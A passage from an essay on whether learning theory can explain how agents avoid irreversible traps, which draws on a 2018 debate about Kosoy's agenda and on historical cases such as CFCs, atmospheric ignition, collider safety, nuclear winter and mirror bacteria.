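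Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admit only *reward-sensitive* environments. After any sequence of actions, the agent must have at least two ways to continue that lead to different total rewards within n further actions, for some fixed n. They considered requiring instead that the agent can always return to where it was, but rejected this because many real mistakes can't be undone, and because an agent that can always recover has less reason to think ahead. An agent in their environments may make a permanent mistake, but its later actions can still affect its reward.

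This condition excludes the two-button panel and the jamming feeder, since nothing the agent does there matters after the mistake, but it does not exclude traps in general. Suppose that after the good button, one action gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0.9, while after the bad button the same actions give 0.1 and 0. Every step now affects the reward, so the environment passes. But an agent that cannot tell the buttons apart still has an expected regret of at least 0.45 in one of the two versions of the panel, compared with 0.5 before. The test can therefore include irreversible losses as long as they are not total, but it does not explain how anyone avoids them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the restriction as a practical way to keep useless environments out of the test, and did not intend it as a claim about the world.

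In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) questions whether performance is the right thing to measure. He argues that an engineer can give a system any level of skill by supplying built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chess ability is good evidence of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things too. A chess program's skill may only be evidence of its programmers' intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

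Chollet's criterion helps with the case of the bird that hatches believing that right-hand levers jam. The bird's caution is built in, so it earns little credit under this criterion, even where the belief is true. A bird that worked out the danger from a visible wire would earn much more. That seems right, and neither the Legg-Hutter measure nor the reward-sensitive test can draw this distinction, because both depend only on how much reward an agent gets.

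Irreversible failure fits less well into this scheme, because efficiency depends on how much experience an agent needs, regardless of what that experience destroys. A bird that learns about jamming by watching a neighbour's feeder jam is as efficient as one that learns the same fact by jamming its own, since each needed only one event, but only the first bird will eat. The benchmark that Chollet built on his definition is a collection of abstract puzzles that assumes only knowledge close to what humans have innately. The difference between the birds hardly matters there, because a wrong answer to one puzzle does not affect the next. The definition also does not explain why humans' innate knowledge suits the world they live in.

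### Is a good average enough?

The critic in the 2018 discussion thought we should ask only for an average over a suitable prior. Suppose a practical algorithm related to AIXI takes a prior as input and does fairly well in our world with a certain simple prior. Evolution produces animals with many different priors, and those with bad ones leave fewer descendants, so an animal with a good prior may well appear. Its success in our world would not be a coincidence, even though it has no guarantee of doing well in almost all environments.

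Kosoy objected that a definition misses part of the concept of intelligence if an agent that meets it merely happens to work well in our world. For example, people fear a hostile artificial intelligence because of what it would do in this universe, not on average across imaginary ones. She also thought a theory should explain why intelligent agents outcompete those that run on instinct, and how evolution could produce general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. Both would be easier to understand if intelligence were effective in all or most environments of some broad kind.

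The evolutionary argument works only if good priors are easy to find. If thirty bits are enough to specify one, there are about a billion candidates, and random trial and error could find it. If it takes a thousand bits, and getting only some of them right brings no benefit, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates, far too many for selection to search. So a good prior must either be short or be reachable through a series of small improvements, and natural selection does not explain why our world has such a prior.

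Selection also tests priors only against dangers that some ancestors met. If two people's priors match on snakes and cliffs but differ on nuclear weapons, selection favours neither person until somebody builds a nuclear weapon. Yet humans, who evolved in a prehistoric environment, went on to reach the Moon. The side defending the agenda took this as a sign that intelligence has a simple core, because selection for a bundle of unrelated tricks would have been very unlikely to produce abilities that work so far outside that environment. The critic suggested a compromise, in which intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. That seems plausible, but it still doesn't explain what hunting and space travel have in common that allows the same innovation to help with both.

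Kosoy's guarantee for every environment in a class explains success in our world only if our world belongs to that class, which is also a fact about the world. She may therefore seem to have merely replaced one coincidence, that the prior suits our world, with another, that the class contains it.

But she has gained something, because the exact prior matters much less in a learnable class. If the class contains only the generous and stingy feeders, a bird that gives the generous one a probability of one in ten tests the right lever once its horizon exceeds nine steps. A bird that gives it one in a thousand needs a horizon of more than 999 steps, but it still tests the lever.

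If we add the jamming feeder, the bird assigns probability g to the generous feeder and j to the jamming feeder. It will test the lever only if g exceeds j by a margin that shrinks as the bird's patience increases. A patient enough bird with g = 0.10 and j = 0.09 tests it, but a bird with g = 0.09 and j = 0.10 never does, however patient it is. Changing each probability by one percentage point can therefore change the bird's behaviour for life. In a learnable class, evolution can easily find a prior that works, because almost any prior will do in the end. Where an agent can't learn about the traps safely, very few priors may work, and success would look like a coincidence unless something in the world explains it.

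A later comment in the discussion narrowed the disagreement. According to it, evolution does explain why animals have good priors, given that there are simple ones to find. But it is a separate fact that some simple prior does well in our universe, and this fact needs an explanation and cannot be proved by Bayesian reasoning. For an agent with unlimited computing power, there is something close to a proof, because such an agent can in effect be born knowing the laws of physics if they are simple enough.

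This partly cures paranoia too. The hypothesis that the true laws hold except when somebody lifts a left arm needs a longer program than the true laws alone. If the exception adds ten bits, the hypothesis is about a thousand times less probable than the true laws, well below the 5 per cent probability that was enough to keep the arm down. But this works only on a reference machine where the true laws have a short description and arbitrary exceptions have long ones. A dogmatic machine is also universal, and it gives the exception a short description.

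The commenter conceded that there is no similar argument for agents with limited computing power, which include every animal. A bird can't simulate atoms to predict whether a wire will pull a latch. It needs rules about wires and latches that are quick to apply and roughly right, and the simplicity of physics doesn't guarantee that such rules exist. I find this the most important point in the exchange, because it leaves unexplained why the agents whose success is in question do well on average.

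### The cost of computing the best policy

Anyone satisfied with Bayes-optimality also has to explain how a real agent could achieve it. Such an agent must consider the reward from each action, what it might learn from the action, and how it would use that information. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4²⁰ (about a trillion) possible histories after twenty steps.

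In 2018 Kosoy suspected that no efficient method could approximate Bayes-optimality in general, but had no proof. She later stated that the problem is NP-hard in the number of states and the number of hypotheses when there are traps. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. According to Kosoy, even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard.

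For some classes without traps, an agent can use a method that takes much less computation. In *posterior sampling*, it draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. It plans for only one environment at a time and never has to calculate what its experiments will teach it. If there are few enough hypotheses, and the best policy for each is easy to compute, its average performance approaches that of a Bayes-optimal agent as the horizon grows. But a bird that uses this method and gives the generous feeder a probability of one in ten has a one in ten chance of stepping on the right-hand lever in its first round. It would lose a few seeds at most if the feeder is the stingy one, but everything if it is the jamming one.

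Legg and Hutter would not count any of this against their definition. They object to including limits on computation in the definition of intelligence, and say that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a reasonable point about what the word means, but the definition is weaker as an explanation of how real agents succeed, because they cannot in general compute the policy it ranks highest.

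However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and some problems with traps are easy. For example, an agent needs no calculation if it knows that a lamp always marks the good button. If people avoid dangers they have never experienced, they may be using approximations that work on the problems they meet, or those problems may be structured enough that the right answer is easy to find.

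## How have people recognised dangers they could not afford to test?

People have several times identified a possible catastrophe before anyone had experienced one. Five such cases differ in what people already knew, what they could safely test and whether they waited for damage before acting.

| Feared outcome | Earlier knowledge | Harmless test | Damage before action? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
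| CFCs destroy the ozone layer | Chemistry of chlorine | Laboratory reactions, air samples | Not before the first ban, but before the treaty | Restrict, then phase out |
| An atomic bomb ignites the air | Theory of fusion in stars | Measuring fusion rates, which nobody did in time | No | Go ahead |
| A particle collider destroys the Earth | Particle physics, astronomy | Similar collisions in nature | No | Go ahead |
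| Nuclear war ruins civilisation | Two bombed cities, weapons tests, climate models | Only for parts of the process | Yes, on a small scale | Keep the weapons and avoid using them |
| Mirror bacteria spread unchecked | Biochemistry, immunology | Only on single molecules | No | Calls not to build them |

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular as refrigerants and spray propellants partly because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases end up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then passes that atom to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine can repeat this cycle thousands of times.

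Chemists could check these steps without harming anything. They could measure the reactions in a laboratory, and James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic.

In the 2018 discussion, a defender of the agenda recalled that people acted against CFCs only once some damage was apparent. If so, the example would be little evidence of how people respond to dangers they must handle correctly the first time. The dates only partly support that recollection. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, when the case against them was still theoretical. Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed binding limits on CFC production two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

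The defender also pointed out, correctly, that CFCs don't give a small group an easy way to destroy all of humanity. The damage was also slow, which mattered a great deal because the forecasts were partly wrong. Molina and Rowland's chemistry implied a gradual thinning of the ozone layer around the world, mostly at high altitudes. The models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds, so nobody predicted a hole over Antarctica, and people underestimated how fast the danger would appear even though they had recognised it correctly.

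Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, noted in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He said that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world could have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s. Chemists could have worked out the danger in the same way, but probably not in time to prevent it.

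### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction across the whole planet. Robert Oppenheimer, later the bomb project's scientific director, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the head of its Chicago laboratory. According to Nautilus, Compton later called this possibility the "ultimate catastrophe".

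*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that two of the project's physicists concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out a bomb igniting the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low. But by the first bomb test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. When the flash lasted much longer than he expected, James Conant, a senior official watching the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

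Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin explained the reasoning in a classified report the following year. A fusion fire can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Very hot air radiates X-rays, and the surrounding air is transparent to them, so most of that energy escapes without heating anything nearby. The three men called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor". The fire dies out wherever this ratio is above 1.

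They did not know the true fusion rate, so they deliberately overestimated it. In one version of the calculation, any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, however slowly they were moving. They also assumed that all 17.7 million electronvolts from each reaction would heat the air. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rate and found that it was lower than the rate assumed in the report.

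Exaggerating the known dangers protects a calculation against wrong numbers, but not against a process that nobody has thought of. The report acknowledged a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could keep itself going, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had written to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

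In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet device tested in 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons. A scientist quoted in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* says that the early testers did not know how reliable their models were, although the models proved to be pretty good. The physicists of July 1945 were right, but they were relying on theory that they had wanted to check.

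### Colliders, and the chance that the argument is wrong

Particle colliders raised a similar fear half a century later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva smash particles together at extreme energies. Physicists considered three ways this might end the world. The collisions might produce a black hole that swallows the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. They might also tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light.

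The main reassurance about colliders is that similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Moon and the stars with energies often much higher than any collider's, yet both have survived. The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything it creates flies off at high speed and has little time to react with matter. A collider's beams meet head-on and might create something slow enough to stay. Physicists assessing RHIC therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. If these collisions made dangerous strange matter, stars would eventually absorb it and explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. This reasoning led to an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year on the chance of disaster.

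How far should anyone trust a number like that? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, we put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

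The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The RHIC calculation on strange matter has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the risk that the calculation was meant to bound.

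An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of his time did not include radioactive heat. The arithmetic was wrong in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The failure most relevant to the ignition problem happened in 1954, when Los Alamos designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test, known as Castle Bravo, killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had made their best estimate of the yield, whereas the ignition report deliberately assumed the worst wherever there was uncertainty, which is a good reason to trust it more.

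A safety case can also use several independent arguments. In their LHC analysis, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argue that small black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If stable, neutral black holes were possible, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million cases. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake shared by all three would make their joint failure about a hundred times more likely.

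For this reason, very small probability estimates deserve little confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should handle such cases, reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to support that figure on its own.

The weak point in this reasoning is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. In their example, society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument. Many physicists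 would find 0.15 per cent absurdly high, because a mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous.

Critics also worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply was that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops it. This is sensible, but it means the formula can't identify dangers. Somebody has to know enough physics to see that strange matter is worth worrying about and pencils are not. In the 2018 discussion, the agenda's side similarly observed that people raised fears about colliders only because they already knew enough to name specific dangers. Early experimenters with electricity knew too little to suspect such dangers or rule them out.

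### Nuclear war

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 showed directly that nuclear weapons kill people, but nobody has observed a war between countries with large nuclear arsenals. Deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, is supposed to avert such a war. A full test of deterrence would risk causing one. The critic in the 2018 discussion used this example to argue that humanity can't fully explore its own situation by experiment.

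The available evidence is therefore indirect. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Such incidents are hard to interpret. This one showed both that the warning system could fail badly and that a person could catch the failure. To estimate the probability of war from it, we would need to know how many other people would have had to make the wrong decision, and how likely each was to make it.

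In 1983 a group of American scientists, including Richard Turco and Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Scientists can study parts of this process without a war. Volcanic eruptions show how particles in the stratosphere cool the ground, and large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke that high. But cities contain different fuel from forests, and scientists still dispute how much soot a burning city would produce and how high it would rise.

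The estimates differ widely as a result. A 2022 study in *Nature Food*, led by Lili Xia, found that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. A 2018 simulation by Los Alamos scientists found that a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would send much less soot into the stratosphere than earlier studies had assumed. The US National Academies' 2025 review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, found important uncertainties at every stage from the fires to the effects on society. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel, due to report in 2027.

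Governments have not needed to settle this question, because the direct effects of the weapons were a strong enough reason to avoid a war. But governments have not removed the danger. Physicists could examine an argument about the colliders and then decide, whereas avoiding nuclear war takes continual effort, as the critic stressed, and a correct decision in one crisis does not prevent war in a later one.

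### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. No one can make one yet, although chemists can make individual mirror-image proteins.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and might largely fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators would probably struggle to digest them. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals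 and plants, and spread with little to stop them. The group recommended that nobody create them, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be dangerous. Scientists discussed which research to restrict at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Some researchers worry that broad restrictions would hinder useful work on mirror-image molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs.

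Biologists can safely test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins. But they can't release the organism to see whether it spreads, so this case is the closest of the five to the panel with two buttons. The crucial difference is that biologists know enough to judge which button looks worse.

The warning could also be mistaken. Mirror bacteria might starve, since much of the food around them has the wrong handedness. But heeding a mistaken warning would only delay some useful research until people learned more, while ignoring a correct one may cause irreversible harm.

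### What does survival prove?

Humanity has so far survived all of these dangers. For nuclear war, this is weak evidence that the risk was small. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since then no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. If the chance of such a war had been 5 per cent every year, the probability of avoiding one for that long would have been about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year, 93 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 5 per cent, but it hardly helps to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, and a risk of 1 per cent a year would make a war more likely than not within 70 years.

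Some writers think the record is even weaker evidence if the catastrophe would have killed everyone. Nobody can look back on their own extinction, so every species that studies its history finds that it has survived. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the catastrophic histories that no observer could find in their own past.

Their simplest example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Over a certain period it has a probability P = 1/2 of happening, and humanity has a probability Q = 1/10 of surviving it. Imagine a thousand planets like the Earth. On 500 of them, no eruption happens. On the other 500 it does, and people survive on only 50. Anyone still alive is therefore on one of 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In general this fraction is

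PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The true probability, 1/2, is 5.5 times as high as 1/11. As Q falls towards zero, the ratio grows without limit, because nobody survives to record an eruption however often eruptions happen. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probabilities we estimate from the historical record for events that would certainly have wiped out humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. The calculation starts from a known probability of catastrophe and works out what survivors will see, whereas real survivors have a record and want to infer the probability from it. Life's survival is itself evidence that the probability is low, because long survival is unlikely on a dangerous planet.

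In a longer version of the volcano example, people survive eleven periods and find evidence of exactly one eruption. They compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11. Under both hypotheses, life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which chance it favours |
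|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the shadow effect. Among survivors, a record with only one eruption is evidence for the more dangerous hypothesis. But survival is much stronger evidence against it, and together they favour the rate observed in the record, one eruption in eleven periods. Thomas concludes that survivors with a long record can estimate the chance from the observed frequency, just as they could estimate a coin's bias by tossing it many times. He regards the opposite conclusion as a form of base-rate neglect, the error of judging one piece of evidence without considering how likely the hypothesis was beforehand.

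Whether this is right depends on whether we can count our own survival as evidence, even though we could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a distance, safe from its volcanoes. She could have found a dead planet, so she can clearly treat the survival of life there as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows all the same facts differs only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and it is hard to see how this could tell them anything about volcanoes. The opposing view is that we should take it for granted that we are observers before we look at any other evidence, which removes most of the force of the first row. Thomas acknowledges that his conclusion depends on contested choices about how to treat this kind of evidence. Still, given the Martian example, anyone who thinks two people with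 the same geological record should draw different conclusions from it needs to explain why.

The dispute also affects the collider case. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that the Earth's survival alone could not show that cosmic catastrophes are rare. They used the Earth's relatively late formation instead, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treat this as correcting a real flaw in the RHIC safety case that nobody had noticed during five years of operation. If Thomas is right, there was no flaw and experts made their mistake in the correction, which still supports the warning that arguments about very small risks are fallible.

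The two methods give similar results here. Tegmark and Bostrom's method implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that a catastrophe such as the decay of empty space happens on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. The simpler method that Thomas defends puts this limit at once in 4.5 billion years.

Past survival is much weaker evidence about new dangers than about old ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. By the calculation Thomas defends, surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000. But nuclear weapons did not exist for almost all of that time, so the calculation leaves out the risks that people have created since.

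The same limit applies to an argument from the 2018 discussion. A defender of the agenda asked why, in billions of years, evolution had never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth, and suggested that large-scale destruction must be hard to cause. The critic replied that most species have died out, and that the death of 99 per cent of humanity would be a disaster even if life recovered. If Thomas is right, the long survival of life counts in favour of the defender's answer, but only for the kinds of organism that evolution has produced. Evolution works by small changes to living things, and a mirror bacterium would need nearly all its molecules reversed at once, so evolution has probably never produced one. Cosmic rays, by contrast, were causing collisions similar to those in a collider long before anyone built one.

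## Can learning theory describe that kind of reasoning?

The people who foresaw these dangers relied on chemistry, physics and biology that others had worked out for different purposes. The critic in the 2018 discussion thought such reasoning generalises better than learning theory can prove. Citing a post called *Not just learning*, the critic argued that once a learning process has produced something that can think, it should steer by thinking and not by trial and error alone.

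The critic had in mind results like the standard guarantee for learning from examples. Suppose a learner has a list of N possible rules, at least one of them correct, and picks any rule that fits all m examples it has seen. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases has at most a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of fitting all m examples. The list contains at most N such rules, so the learner's chance of picking one is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. With a million rules and 1,700 examples, the chance of picking a rule that is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time is below 4 per cent.

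This proof holds only if future cases come at random from the same source as the examples, and the first atomic bomb did not. Physicists took laws they had tested on small samples in laboratories and applied them to the whole atmosphere. They were right, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Such extrapolation can also go wrong, as it did when chemists' models left out the reactions in polar clouds that caused the ozone hole. The critic's claim is therefore correct about this guarantee, but it doesn't follow that thinking can always be trusted where the proof doesn't apply.

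The agenda's defenders appealed to its broad sense of "learning" and added that existing algorithms already do more than trial and error. Posterior sampling, for example, only follows policies that suit an environment drawn from the agent's current beliefs. If those beliefs rule out every environment in which some action is good, the agent never tries that action.

### A 5 per cent chance that nuclear war is good

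The critic asked what happens if the agent is not quite certain and gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Each time the agent draws an environment from its beliefs, it has a 5 per cent chance of drawing one where war is the best policy, and if it does, it starts a war.

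Peace does not correct the mistake. The two hypotheses differ only about what happens after a war, so a peaceful year is equally probable under both and the agent's beliefs stay where they were. Its chance of having started a war within n periods is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 51 per cent after 14 periods and 87 per cent after 40. Greater confidence only postpones the war. An agent that gives the pro-war hypothesis one chance in a thousand reaches even odds after 693 periods.

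A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose lasting peace is worth 0.6 under both hypotheses, and war is worth 0.7 if it is beneficial and 0 if it is a disaster. Starting a war then has an expected value of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, so the agent keeps the peace. It would do so even if a beneficial war were worth the maximum of 1. Posterior sampling draws an environment without using these values, so it would start a war just as often if the possible gain over peace were only 0.001.

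Posterior sampling also never runs an experiment purely to find something out. At every moment it follows the best policy for an environment that it treats as known, and an agent that really knew its environment would have no reason to pay for a test. Suppose that a harmless study costs 0.001 and would reveal for certain whether war is beneficial. A Bayes-optimal agent would commission it, because

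0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.001 = 0.604,

which is slightly better than the 0.6 it gets without the study. The posterior sampler either keeps the peace or starts a war, and never commissions the study.

This is an important omission, because harmless tests were a large part of how chemists came to understand the danger to the ozone layer. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the usual method. If an unproven theory predicts a trap, scientists test a less dangerous prediction of the same theory, at the lowest risk they can. Suppose a theory has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and a laboratory test has a 90 per cent chance of giving a particular result if the theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing that result raises the theory's probability to 32 per cent, and a second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 81 per cent, without anyone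 going near the trap.

Learning theory can describe such an agent, since this is ordinary Bayesian updating. But posterior sampling was a poor example for the agenda's side to choose. Its guarantees are for environments where a bad draw causes only a limited loss, and the critic was talking about environments where the loss is not limited.

Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or greatly reduce its probability. The agent's initial policy leans towards the more likely hypothesis, that war is bad, so it would lose value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis were true than if the anti-war one were. An agent that penalises hypotheses on which its own policy does badly would be left with the anti-war hypothesis, and would follow the policy suited to that hypothesis. Kosoy suggested that one might formalise this as a search for a fixed point, a combination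 of beliefs and policy in which neither changes when the agent adjusts it to the other. She offered no proof, so her answer is a conjecture.

Whether it works depends on the initial policy. Suppose the agent is initially a posterior sampler that draws a new environment every period, with a discount factor of 0.99 per period. On average, about 84 per cent of the weight the agent gives to its future falls after war begins. If war is a disaster, the agent's regret is therefore 0.84 × 0.6, or about 0.50. If war is beneficial, the agent loses only the small advantage of having started it sooner, and its regret is 0.16 × 0.1, or about 0.016. The agent does much worse on the *anti-war* hypothesis, so it would penalise that hypothesis.

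If the agent starts from the Bayes-optimal policy, the result is the one Kosoy expected. That policy has no regret if war is a disaster and a regret of 0.1 if war is beneficial, so the agent penalises the pro-war hypothesis. The formal version that Kosoy sketched in the same discussion uses a slightly randomised Bayes-optimal policy. But a Bayes-optimal agent already avoids war before it discards any hypothesis. In this example at least, weighing the stakes prevents the war, and discarding the hypothesis afterwards adds little.

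### Human lives as episodes

Kosoy had a second way of fitting human caution into learning theory. In episodic reinforcement learning, an agent goes through many separate episodes, and a disaster in one does not carry over to the next. A chess program that loses a game can start another with all its pieces. In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy very roughly compared human history to episodic learning, with each life as one episode. Somebody who eats a deadly mushroom dies, but others see what happened and avoid that kind of mushroom.

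The critic thought individual lives were the wrong level for studying civilisation-level traps. Dealing with CFCs took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in one lifetime. Kosoy replied that her model allowed for this, because people in later episodes use what people in earlier ones found out, which makes the sequence of episodes a learning process.

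The critic then argued that if lives are episodes and the learning is stored in the policy, people should be born knowing what their ancestors learned, and nobody would need history. Instead, people have to summarise data, build models and communicate across generations, which the critic did not regard as reinforcement learning. Kosoy thought this took the analogy too literally. People are not born with the knowledge, but acquiring it is much easier than rediscovering it. By "reinforcement learning" she meant only that the process as a whole satisfies a certain kind of performance guarantee, whatever goes on inside it.

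The formal definitions support Kosoy here. A policy can depend on the agent's entire history, which includes all earlier episodes if the agent's life is made up of many. If the agent is humanity rather than a newborn, its history contains every experiment anyone has ever done, so the newborn's ignorance is not an objection.

However, an agent in the theory can consult its entire history without effort, which humanity cannot do. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795. In the 1860s, when many doctors believed that the juice worked because of its acid, the navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Scurvy later returned on polar expeditions. The sailors of the previous century had provided good evidence about lemons, but their successors received a summary of it with the wrong explanation.

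So the critic was right that much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to record, how to explain it and whom to tell. A model that automatically gives the agent its whole history assumes this problem is already solved. We can still call the solution part of "the learning algorithm", but that doesn't explain how it works.

### Being taught

A toddler can learn about a new toy by banging it on the floor, watching another child play with it, listening to an adult's instructions or imagining what it might do. Only the first is trial and error by the toddler. A theory of learning that also covered the others would be closer to what the critic had in mind, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant has spent much of his career working on such a theory.

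Valiant founded computational learning theory, the field that produced guarantees like the one about a million rules. In his *Strachey Lecture* at Oxford in 2019, he summarised his approach to defining intelligence as a way of reconciling machine learning and reasoning. His earlier work on what he calls robust logic shows how the two can fit together. A system first learns rules from examples, with a known limit on how often each rule is wrong. It then chains the rules together to reach conclusions that no example contained. If a conclusion depends on twenty rules, each wrong in at most one case in a thousand, the conclusion is wrong in at most 2 per cent of cases.

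This proof partly answers the claim that principles of thinking generalise better than learning theory can prove, because it is about reasoning and covers combinations of facts that the learner has never met together. But it applies only to cases from the same source as the examples. A rule that fails in one case in a thousand in the laboratory may fail every time inside a fireball, where the 2 per cent limit no longer holds.

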